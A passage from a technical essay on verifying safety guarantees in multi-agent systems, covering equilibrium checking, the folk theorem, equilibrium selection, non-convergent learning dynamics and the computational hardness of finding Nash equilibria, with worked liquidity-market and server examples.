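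How much rational verification benefits depends on the agents' goals. For LTL goals, the new algorithms change little, since the second step already used parity games and translating the goals takes most of the computation. For mean-payoff goals, they speed up the punishment step, but the program must still search over combinations of payoffs. An agent's punishment level may differ from state to state, so the program must choose which level each agent will accept along the path. Ten agents with five possible levels each have 9,765,625 combinations. With a fixed number of agents and a GR(1) property, this search adds only a polynomial factor, so the whole check should now take quasipolynomial time. If the number of agents isn't fixed, the problem is still NP-complete.

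Stricter forms of equilibrium are similarly hard to check computationally. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (November 2026) studies whether a relaxed version of subgame-perfect equilibrium exists with the agents' payoffs within given bounds. This problem is NP-complete for both parity and mean-payoff games, as was already known for subgame-perfect equilibrium itself. The relaxed version takes polynomial time when each agent's only goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, as with the robots in the passage.

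Dorfman and Zwick also show that knowing how low the others can hold an agent's payoff does not tell them how to do it. They prove that finding the best strategies in a mean-payoff game is as hard when all the values are given as when none are, up to polynomial factors. It remains as hard even when one player's best strategy is also given and only the other's must be found. Checking strategies is much easier, because a program given one for each player can verify in polynomial time that both are optimal.

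This asymmetry matters when one organisation relies on another's verification. If a supplier states only that each robot can always secure an average of 0.3, the customer may have to solve the game again to check the claim. If the supplier also sends the strategy "always take the detour", the customer can quickly confirm that it earns 0.3 whatever the other robot does. The customer then knows, without trusting the supplier's software, that each robot averages at least 0.3 in every equilibrium.

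### Checking agents one at a time

Even a polynomial algorithm is too slow if it has to build the whole system first. Ten robots with 20 internal states each have about 10 trillion joint states. Łukasz Mikulski, Wojciech Jamroga and Damian Kurpiewski have used assume-guarantee reasoning to break up such problems when checking strategic ability, which means whether a group of agents has a strategy that achieves a property whatever everyone else does. In alternating-time temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to express strategic ability, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that group A has such a strategy for φ. Their method is for agents with imperfect information, so each agent's strategy can depend only on what that agent observes.

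Suppose the ten robots form a line. Each picks up parcels from the shelf behind it and puts them on the shelf in front, and the shelves never fill up. To check whether the robots together can keep parcels arriving at the end of the line, the engineer gives each robot a contract instead of modelling all ten at once. The contract's assumption is that parcels keep arriving on the shelf behind the robot, and its guarantee is that parcels keep arriving on the shelf in front.

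For each robot, a model checker looks for a strategy that meets the guarantee under this assumption. If two states can summarise what the rest of the line does to a robot's shelf, each check covers 40 combinations, and all ten cover 400. If every check succeeds and parcels keep arriving at the first shelf, the robots' strategies together solve the original problem. The argument runs from the first robot to the last, so it avoids the circular reasoning about "eventually" that fails for Abadi and Lamport's two programs. If the last robot also had to return empty crates to the first before it could continue, the contracts would form a loop and this argument would no longer work.

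Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski prove that their rules are sound, so a successful set of local checks establishes the ability of the whole group. Someone still has to find suitable assumptions. If the assumptions leave out too much of what the other agents do, a local check can fail even though the group has the ability. A version from November 2025 extends the method to stochastic systems, where it checks whether the group can achieve the property with at least a given probability.

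The checks show that the ten robots could keep the parcels moving, but not that they will. If different firms own the robots, one firm may prefer to leave its robot idle to save electricity. The method is more useful for checking whether a component's neighbours could act together to cause harm. If they have no joint strategy that leads to the harm, even with full knowledge of the system, the component is safe whatever they want.

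Rational verification also involves questions about ability. A state is punishing for agent j exactly when the others have a joint strategy that makes j fail, so checking agents one at a time might make EVE's second step feasible for larger systems. But if a check fails to find a punishment that exists, the analysis will miss some equilibria, and one of them may be the jam. For a safety claim, the engineer should treat every state that the local checks leave undecided as punishing. This may produce false alarms, but it won't hide an equilibrium.

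## Many equilibria: which one does the guarantee cover?

Suppose two firms provide liquidity to a small market, meaning they stand ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell. A verified selling program depends on at least one of them staying in the market each day. Every morning, each provider decides whether to stay or withdraw without seeing the other's decision. If both stay, they share the risk and earn 2 each. A provider that stays alone absorbs every sale and loses 3. A provider that withdraws earns 0.

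| | B stays | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **A withdraws** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each provider does best to stay if the other stays and to withdraw if the other withdraws, so there are two equilibria in deterministic strategies, one where both stay and one where both withdraw. In a third equilibrium, each stays with probability 0.6. If B stays with probability p, A expects 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 from staying, which is 0 when p = 0.6. Withdrawing also earns 0, so A has no reason to change, and the same is true for B.

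The guarantee "at least one provider stays" always holds in the first equilibrium and never holds in the second. It fails on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of days in the third. An A-Nash check would correctly reject the guarantee, but the engineers would still not know which equilibrium to expect.

### Agents that play different equilibria

The providers may also fail to reach any of the three equilibria. If A plays its part of the first and B plays its part of the second, A stays alone and loses 3. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because A would rather have withdrawn and B would rather have stayed.

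This can break a guarantee that passed the check. "No provider loses money" is true when both stay and when both withdraw, but false when A stays alone. A tool like EVE would certify it because it checks only deterministic strategies. Mixing the other equilibria can also hurt the selling program. If A stays with probability 0.6 while B always withdraws, the market is empty on 40% of days.

Mismatches of this kind do occur between AI agents. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models wrote strategies for a game about crossing a narrow bridge, and Grok 4.1 Fast's way of deciding who does what was incompatible with GPT 5.2's. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often settle on arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together, according to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025). Researchers test for this with "cross-play", pairing agents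 that were trained separately. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) recounts that agents that scored well together in the card game Hanabi failed in cross-play.

Driving may be easier. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five separate training runs and found that they did about as well with one another as with their own training partners. All five runs used the same training method, though, so the result is weaker evidence about cars from different manufacturers.

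### The folk theorem

There are far more equilibria when the same agents meet repeatedly. Game theorists knew the main result by the 1950s, before anyone had published it, so they call it the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it in terms of each player's reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. For a liquidity provider this is 0, because the worst its rival can do is withdraw, and the provider can then withdraw too.

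If some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above its reservation value, and the players care enough about the future, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them exactly those averages. The proof extends the two shops' rule of pricing low permanently after a price cut. Everyone follows the pattern until one player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its reservation value forever.

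The providers show how strange these equilibria can be. Suppose they value tomorrow's profit at δ = 0.999 of today's, and follow this plan: A stays alone for the first T days, then both stay forever, and if either ever departs from the plan, both withdraw for good. Following the plan is worth

−3(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + 2δᵀ/(1 − δ)

to A at the start, while withdrawing is worth 0. A therefore follows the plan as long as δᵀ ≥ 0.6, which allows T to be as high as 510. A can lose money every day for more than a year, in equilibrium, because the later profits are worth more.

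No pattern of play is worse for a provider than staying alone every day, so the same threat can support any other 510-day opening, including one in which nobody is ever in the market. A finite record can violate a safety property, and if some record of up to 510 days does, so does some equilibrium. The 510-day limit rises as the providers become more patient. For patient agents like these, proving that a safety property holds in every equilibrium is therefore about as hard as proving that it holds whatever they do.

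Only the reservation values still restrict the equilibria, since no equilibrium can give an agent a payoff below its reservation value. The detour in the warehouse ruled out the jam by raising each robot's reservation value above zero.

The problem remains when software replaces people. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives a version of the theorem in which a computer can carry out every strategy. Limiting memory doesn't help much either. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024), equilibria whose strategies depend on only a fixed number of past rounds still come as close as desired to any payoffs the theorem allows.

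A known last day can reduce the number of equilibria in some games. In the first section's pricing game, it leaves only the low-price equilibrium. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so both shops cut prices then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. But Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a small chance of facing an irrational opponent can bring back the full range of outcomes in a long game. The liquidity game has many equilibria even without that chance, whether or not the game has an end. For example, the providers can agree to stay only on Tuesdays, and neither gains by departing from that timetable on any day.

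The usual proof also assumes that players see one another's actions. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends the theorem to players who observe one another imperfectly, and *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies which networks of players the theorem holds for. So hidden actions may not shrink the set of equilibria by much.

The theorem only shows that these equilibria exist. A real firm seems unlikely to lose money for 510 days because of a rival's threat. An engineer who wants to ignore that case needs a reason to expect some equilibria and not others.

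### Predicting which equilibrium agents choose

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in 1988. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. Both staying payoff-dominates both withdrawing, since each provider gets 2 instead of 0. Risk dominance favors the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the equilibrium where each player makes the better choice for someone who thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw. Staying then gives (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 on average and withdrawing gives 0, so both withdrawing is risk-dominant.

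Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which predicts that the providers stay. Harsanyi later decided to use only risk dominance, which predicts that they withdraw. The selling program's guarantee would have been true under the first theory and false under the second, even though the market was the same. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) instead estimates the strength of each player's incentives and selects the equilibrium with the highest theoretical probability, but it doesn't always give a unique answer.

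Experiments with people don't support either criterion as a general rule. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data on 970 participants from eight earlier experiments on such games. For each game, they calculated how likely the other player can be to play safe before the risky, more profitable action stops being the best choice. In the liquidity game this threshold is 0.4, because staying is the better choice as long as the chance that the other withdraws is below 40%. A higher threshold made people more likely to take the risk, but across games with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, the share who took it by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. In a new experiment, people who played sixteen such games at once took the risk less often at intermediate thresholds than people in the earlier studies, who had played one game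 at a time.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites theoretical work in which small, persistent mistakes eventually lead a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but this long-run result is little help in predicting which equilibrium will hold on the day the program has to sell. For AI agents, the equilibrium may also depend on who supplies the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), whose tests included two games of this type, reports that cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models.

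### Telling agents which equilibrium to play

An industry body could publish a standard under which both providers stay. But Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to play a particular equilibrium can be uninformative. If a player wants the other to take the risky action regardless of what it plans to do itself, it will promise to take that action either way, so the promise gives no information about its plans.

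In the liquidity game, a provider that plans to withdraw earns 0 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to lie. Suppose the payoffs change slightly, so that a withdrawing provider earns 1 if its rival stays, perhaps by selling its holdings to that rival. Both staying is still an equilibrium, but now even a provider that plans to withdraw wants its rival to stay, so it has a reason to lie and Aumann's objection applies.

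The objection has some experimental support. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) describes an experiment by Cooper and colleagues on a game in which the safe action always paid the same, as withdrawing does. Pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with one in which players had a reason to lie. After both players had announced the risky action, they chose it 96% of the time in the first game and 50% in the second.

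Charness's own experiment gave a more hopeful result, even though its players also had a reason to lie. When one player sent a message and then chose an action, the receiver took the risky action after 94% of messages announcing it. Without messages, players took it 35% of the time. But when senders had to fix their action before writing the message, players took the risky action only 52% of the time after such a message, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without messages. By analogy, a standard published before firms choose their software may be more persuasive than a firm's description of software it has already installed. This is only suggestive, because the participants were students playing for small sums.

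A mediator can also send each agent a private recommendation. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best to follow its own, given that the others follow theirs. Providers would not follow recommendations to take turns keeping the market open, because the one told to stay alone would lose 3 and would rather withdraw, while the one told to rest would rather stay. Threats about future days couldn't make them take turns either, because each would lose an average of 1.5 a day, which is worse than its reservation value. Telling both to stay every day is the only recommendation that both will follow and that always keeps at least one provider in the market.

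Even then, a provider should follow the recommendation only if it is at least 60% sure that the other has received it and will follow it too. If both expect the other to ignore the mediator, withdrawing is still an equilibrium.

### Bounds that hold in every equilibrium

It may be possible to avoid predicting an equilibrium by proving that none of them is too bad. The price of anarchy is the total cost to all agents in the worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest total cost that anyone could achieve by directing them all. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a general way to bound it. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost when everyone follows the strategies s, and let C(s) be the sum of these costs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two sets of strategies s and s*,

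Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

The left-hand side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched to its part of s* while everyone else stayed with s. Suppose s is an equilibrium and s* has the lowest possible total cost. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side, and therefore at most λC(s*) + μC(s). If μ is below 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

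Suppose several programs share some servers, and each server's delay rises linearly with the number of programs using it. Games like this are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the total delay in equilibrium is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5 times the minimum. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four agents choose among six resources, and the delay on each resource equals the number of agents using it. The minimum total delay is 4, when each agent uses a different resource. That is an equilibrium, but so is each agent choosing uniformly at random, which gives an expected delay of 1.5 per agent. The expected total is then 6, which is within the bound of 10.

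The proof uses very little about equilibrium, so the bound holds under much weaker assumptions. It covers correlated equilibria and the long-run average when every agent is a no-regret learner, even if their behaviour never settles down. The bound loosens gradually if agents make errors. If each agent's cost is at most 10% above what it would be after any switch, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, notes that the bound can fail to extend to games with private information when agents' preferences are correlated, as they may be when several firms use the same model.

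The liquidity game isn't smooth. For profits, the inequality requires the left-hand side to be at least λ times the best total minus μ times the current total. If both providers have withdrawn, each would lose 3 by staying alone, so the left-hand side is −3 − 3 = −6, while the right-hand side is 4λ. No positive λ satisfies the inequality, as expected when the worst equilibrium earns nothing out of a possible 4.

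Even where the average total wait is bounded, a single round can be much worse. If the four agents above choose at random, they all pick the same server in one round out of 216, and each waits 4 units, for a total of 16. A controller that needs a reply within 3 units will fail in that round, although the average total is only 6. An average of at most 10 guarantees only that a total of 16 occurs in at most 62.5% of rounds. The total can also fall while one agent waits much longer, if many others each wait slightly less. Engineers cannot simply substitute the longest wait for the total, because the proof depends on the objective being a sum over agents, as the lecture notes *Approximation in Algorithmic Game Theory* emphasise.

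### When separate games are joined

Equilibria do not combine as easily as contracts do. Suppose A provides liquidity in two markets, with B as the other provider in the first and C in the second. Considered separately, each market has an equilibrium in which both providers stay and A earns 2. Now suppose A's bank charges it 3 for the extra capital it needs to be in both markets. A would earn 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 by staying in both and 2 by staying in only one, so it withdraws from one, say the first. B would lose 3 as the only remaining provider there, so it withdraws too. The first market then has no providers, even though neither B nor the market's rules have changed.

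The link doesn't have to involve money. Suppose A can earn 1 in the morning by quoting customers a poor price and 0 by quoting a fair one. If the morning were the only game, the poor price would be A's best choice. In the afternoon, A and B play the original liquidity game, and both stay if A's morning price was fair and withdraw if it was poor. Either way, they are playing an equilibrium of the afternoon game. But over the whole day, a poor price earns A 1 + 0 = 1 and a fair one earns 0 + 2 = 2, so the poor price is no longer A's best response.

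In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), Ghani, Hedges and colleagues regard such effects as the main obstacle to building large games out of small ones. *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018) shows that two games can have the same equilibria but behave differently when joined to other games. Replacing a neighbour's software with a version that has the same equilibria may therefore still break a larger system.

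Bounds on total welfare combine better. Sinha's *Smooth Games, Price of Anarchy and Composability of Auctions* presents a proof that smooth mechanisms, which include many common auctions, stay smooth when they run side by side. The combined bound still covers only total welfare.

Ghani and colleagues handle equilibria by describing how agents respond in every possible context, which consists of what has already happened and how later events will reward each choice. A's description would include its willingness to stay in both markets if B and C stay and the bank charges A no more than 2 extra. An engineer can use this description as an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption includes the limit on the charge, and would see before joining the markets that a charge of 3 violates that assumption.

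## Why learning agents may never reach equilibrium

Whether learning agents reach an equilibrium depends on the game and on the learning dynamic, the rule by which agents revise their strategies from round to round. Economists often defend the equilibrium assumption by arguing that agents may start with poor strategies but improve with practice. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), summarise this defence as "the players will eventually get there". If this were right, an engineer could wait for the neighbouring agents to settle and then rely on a guarantee proved for equilibria.

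### Circling the equilibrium

Matching pennies is the earlier bit-matching game played with coins. A wants the coins to differ, B wants them to match, and in the only equilibrium both show heads half the time. Let x be the amount by which A's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for B. When B shows too many heads, A should show fewer, and when A shows too many, B should show more. Suppose both adjust a little after every round:

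xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.1xₜ.

Squaring and adding gives xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = 1.01(xₜ² + yₜ²), so the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per round. The pair also turns through about 5.7 degrees per round, completing a circuit roughly every 63 rounds. The players therefore spiral outwards, even though each always moves in the direction that improves their own odds.

Suppose a verified component is safe only while the players stay within 0.4 of equilibrium. If they start at a distance of 0.1, they leave the safe region after 279 rounds, on their fifth circuit. But their average position over those rounds is less than 0.02 from equilibrium because opposite sides of each circuit nearly cancel, so an engineer who looked only at averages would think the players had almost settled.

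Many convergence theorems about learning concern averages over time, but safety depends on every point along the learning path. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists cases in which the averages behave well while the path cycles, diverges or is chaotic.

Smaller adjustments only delay the players' exit. With steps of 0.05 instead of 0.1, they leave after 1,111 rounds. If they adjusted continuously, they would circle forever at their original distance from the equilibrium.

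### Cycles, hidden payoffs and chaos

Averages can fail to settle too. In fictitious play, introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the other's whole record so far. The averages converge in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which they don't. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player A earns a point if the numbers match, and player B earns a point if its number is one higher than A's, counting 1 as the number after 3.

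The players cycle through (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1), repeating each pair for a while before moving on. Eventually each run lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so a run that has just ended always makes up about 32% of all play so far, which is enough to keep the averages moving. One player earns 1 in every round, so together they do better than at equilibrium, where they would earn only 2/3 between them. But a component that needs each number to come up regularly would have to wait longer and longer for it.

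A cleverer learning rule might avoid such cycles but still not reach equilibrium if the dynamic is uncoupled, meaning that each agent's rule can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the other agents' payoffs. This is a natural assumption about programs from competing firms. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one.

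*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and sketches a proof, for smooth rules that depend only on current behaviour. Three players sit in a circle, each with two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player. They can't all succeed, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one. A player is willing to mix only if the next player mixes in exactly the right proportion, and that proportion depends on the first player's payoffs. The proof then runs as follows:

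1. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule cannot use.
2. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability changes, but its rule stays the same. The rule must leave player 1 at rest at each of these probabilities, since each belongs to the equilibrium of some game.
3. Near equilibrium, player 1's rule therefore does nothing to correct player 1's own deviation. The same is true of the other two.
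4. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve then has zeros on its diagonal, so the real parts of its eigenvalues sum to zero. Deviations die out at a steady rate only if all of these are negative, which is impossible.

Matching pennies shows the same pattern, since the change in x depends only on y.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) showed that agents who experiment at random and remember two rounds can reach an equilibrium in deterministic strategies whenever one exists. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that one round of memory is not enough, and that no uncoupled rule with finite memory makes agents' probabilities converge to equilibrium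 in every game.

Under this rule, the two liquidity providers in the previous section would take ten days on average to settle into fixed behaviour, and they would be equally likely to settle on both staying or both withdrawing. While both were still choosing at random, neither would be in the market on about a quarter of the days. With ten agents, ten actions each and one equilibrium, the search takes around 10²⁰ rounds, or about three million years at a million rounds per second.

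These examples might be unusual, so *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with random payoffs. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every action i and chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). After each round, Qᵢ becomes (1 − α)Qᵢ plus the payoff that action i would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. Here α is the rate of forgetting, and β is how strongly the player favours high scores. A version of this rule describes fairly well how people learn simple games.

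In simulations with three players and 20 actions each, the players followed a regular cycle when α, their rate of forgetting, was 0.038, but behaved chaotically when it was 0.037. An engineer would have little hope of measuring a neighbour's α that precisely. With α = 0.01, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

Sanders and colleagues also calculated which settings make the players converge to a single fixed point in games with many actions. The range of these settings shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Real markets and networks don't have random payoffs, and their structure may make learning more stable, but the engineer would have to show that it does. Even a fixed point may not be a Nash equilibrium, because forgetting makes the players' choices more random.

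### The impossibility theorem and its correction

Milionis and colleagues went beyond particular learning rules and uncoupled ones to consider every continuous, deterministic rule without memory, including rules that use everyone's payoffs. They proved that in some games, any such rule has starting points from which play does not end at an equilibrium.

The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. A convergent rule would have to pull the whole space of mixed strategies onto that loop without tearing the space or moving the loop. This is impossible because the space has no holes, just as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing. Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. This version holds for a family of similar games, with ε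 up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

In February 2026, two of the theorem's authors, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, and their co-author Oliver Biggar narrowed this conclusion. They point out that the theorem about exact equilibria depends on two strong conditions:

- The game is degenerate. In a two-player game, this means that some mixed strategy using k actions has more than k best responses, which requires a numerical coincidence. Almost all games are non-degenerate.
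- Convergence has a demanding definition. Every equilibrium has to be a rest point, and some measure of progress must fall at every other point and have the same value throughout each connected set of equilibria, such as the loop.

Without the second condition, a trivial rule converges in every game by picking one equilibrium and moving everybody straight towards it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule's target is one point of the loop, not the whole loop. The theorem about approximate equilibria doesn't need the first condition, but it also concerns convergence to the whole set.

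So topology does not rule out learning in general. Another flaw in the trivial rule is that somebody has to find the equilibrium before anyone can move towards it.

Loops of equilibria are not always coincidences, however. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies local equilibria in games where players choose numbers, such as prices or quantities. At a local equilibrium, no player can improve their payoff to first order by slightly changing their own choice. In one of the paper's games, two players with opposite interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is quadratic. The local equilibria form a six-edged loop and one separate point. If the target is the set of approximate local equilibria, the barrier to stable learning survives small changes to the payoffs.

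Their result covers standard deterministic methods, such as gradient updates and momentum, when the goal is to make the whole set of equilibria stable. It does not cover methods that are randomised, discontinuous or aimed at one selected equilibrium. It also means that one cannot prove convergence to the whole set by finding a continuous measure that falls at every step.

### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

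Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomize their actions, so a program only has to find one, not decide whether one exists. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of finding one with a class of problems called PPAD.

A typical PPAD problem is to find the end of a line. The problem can be pictured as a huge collection of numbered rooms, each with at most one entrance from another room and at most one exit to another. A short program computes where each room's doors lead. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance, so the line from there must end somewhere, and you have to find an end other than your starting point. Following the exits always leads to one, but with room numbers 100 bits long there can be about 10³⁰ rooms. At a billion rooms per second, the walk could take 40 trillion years.

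Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in PPAD, including the end of the line and finding fixed points of continuous functions. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. A proof would show that P ≠ PPAD, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. The evidence that none exists is that researchers have failed to find one for decades, and that algorithms that can only evaluate the function at points of their choice need exponentially many evaluations to find a fixed point, as Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*.

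None of this relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Some sharper estimates for equilibria rely on a similar hypothesis about PPAD. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not contradict this second hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to base a safety argument on that hypothesis.

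Unless P = PPAD, no learning rule can both compute each step quickly and reach an equilibrium of every game in a reasonable number of steps. If such a rule existed, anyone could find an equilibrium quickly by simulating the learners. This argument doesn't exclude rules with quick steps that take exponentially long to converge.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that those are out of reach too. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if some rule converges to equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps takes only polynomial time to compute, then P = PPAD. They proved three results that support it:

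- **Moving straight towards one equilibrium.** If each step of this rule were quick to compute, P would equal PPAD. A single step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and they give a fast algorithm for finding equilibria on a given line.
- **Dividing the space into slices.** Their second convergent rule cuts the strategy space into slices and moves towards an equilibrium in each, with adjustments at the borders. If its steps were quick to compute, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly. An algorithm could tell whether a game has only one equilibrium, an NP-hard question, by checking whether the step from a random point aims directly at an equilibrium.
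- **Any rule with a measure of progress.** If a rule and a measure that improves at every step were both quick to compute, every PPAD problem would also be a local search problem, one that can be solved by repeatedly making improvements until none is left. Most researchers believe this is false.

The third result matters most for verification. To prove that the neighbours will settle, an engineer would naturally look for a measure that improves at every step, but probably no efficient measure works for every game.

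The conjecture is still open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be hard to prove. Someone who queries a rule that supposedly converges at a few points may receive only tiny steps that follow a well-known formula, and learn nothing about where the equilibria are.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A contract might assume only that most neighbours play close to a best response. In an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium, at most a share δ of the agents could gain more than ε by unilaterally changing strategy. It seems plausible that learners would reach such an equilibrium more easily.

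The PCP theorem for PPAD, from autumn 2026, shows that it is not always easier. The theorem is named after probabilistically checkable proofs, which underlie similar results for NP. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured it about ten years earlier. An internal OpenAI model produced the proof, which appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection*.

*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) describes the statement in terms of circuits, which have variables between 0 and 1 and gates that relate them, such as "z equals x plus y". The gates can form loops, so finding values that satisfy them is a fixed-point problem. The theorem is that, for some constants ε and δ above zero, this problem is PPAD-hard even if every gate may be off by ε and a share δ of the gates may fail completely.

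The same hardness also applies to large networks of agents. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the theorem makes weak equilibria PPAD-hard to find even when each agent has two actions and interacts directly with at most three others. Unless P = PPAD, no efficient learning rule can quickly bring nearly all the agents close to a best response in every such network. The OpenAI version is also "quasilinear", meaning that the size of the translated problem grows only slightly faster than that of the original, so little of the difficulty is lost.

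A similar obstacle arises in markets. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) studies markets in which buyers spend fixed budgets and some goods may be slightly over- or undersupplied. The theorem implies that suitable prices are hard to find even if each buyer's purchases only have to be nearly the best the buyer can afford.

However, the constants could be tiny, and the theorem covers worst-case networks, not typical ones. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that the circuit problem becomes easy once the permitted error reaches 1/6 or more than a fifth of the gates are allowed to fail. These thresholds don't translate directly into shares of agents.

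Small games are more manageable. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) improves the efficient approximation for two players, using an algorithm for which OpenAI's Codex contributed much of the design. According to Deng and colleagues, the best guarantee is now that neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by changing strategy when payoffs range from 0 to 1. In the liquidity game, where payoffs range from −3 to 2, each provider could still miss out on up to about 1.5 a day. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees weaken towards 1, which is the full range of payoffs and so no guarantee.

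Deng and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm could guarantee even a very loose level, such as 0.99, for every fixed number of players, then efficient algorithms could also guarantee levels as tight as anyone wanted.

### Games in which learning works

In some games, learners do reach equilibrium, and an engineer can sometimes rely on their path as well as their destination.

**Potential games** are the most useful case for safety. In a potential game, whenever one agent alone switches strategy, a single function Φ changes by exactly as much as the quantity that agent is trying to minimize. In the earlier example of programs that share servers, suppose each program waits as many seconds as there are programs on its server. Let a server with n programs contribute 1 + 2 + … + n to Φ. If a program moves from a server with n programs to one that had m, its wait changes from n to m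 + 1 seconds. Φ loses the term n and gains the term m + 1, so it also changes by m + 1 − n.

Every selfish move therefore lowers Φ. If four programs start on the same server, Φ is 10. As three of them move in turn to empty servers, Φ falls to 7, 5 and then 4, at which point no program can gain by moving. Because the number of arrangements is finite, this process always ends at an equilibrium, although it can take very long in large games.

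The falling potential also limits which states the programs can pass through. Suppose the four programs start with two on one server and one each on two others, so Φ is 5. Three programs on one server would alone contribute 6 to Φ, so no server can ever hold three. A contract can assume this from the first round, without predicting which equilibrium the programs will reach.

The guarantee of reaching equilibrium holds only if programs move one at a time and only to reduce their own wait. If all four programs are on one server and another is empty, they may all move there at once, then move together again, and continue this way forever, each waiting 4 seconds every time. Common interests don't prevent this. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds chaos among strongly aligned agents who learn in fixed steps, and even their average results are worse than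 at equilibrium.

**Zero-sum games** have methods that reach equilibrium without averaging. In matching pennies, the players spiral outwards because each reacts to where the other was. An optimistic learner instead assumes that the other's latest change will continue, and replaces yₜ with 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁).

If B does the same with x, the distance from equilibrium soon starts to shrink by about 0.5% per round. Players who start 0.1 away never get more than 0.101 away, and after 279 rounds they are about 0.025 away. The table compares the possibilities.

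| How the players update | Change in distance per round | Rounds until they leave the safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Both plainly, in steps of 0.1 | +0.5% | 279 |
| Both plainly, in steps of 0.05 | +0.12% | 1,111 |
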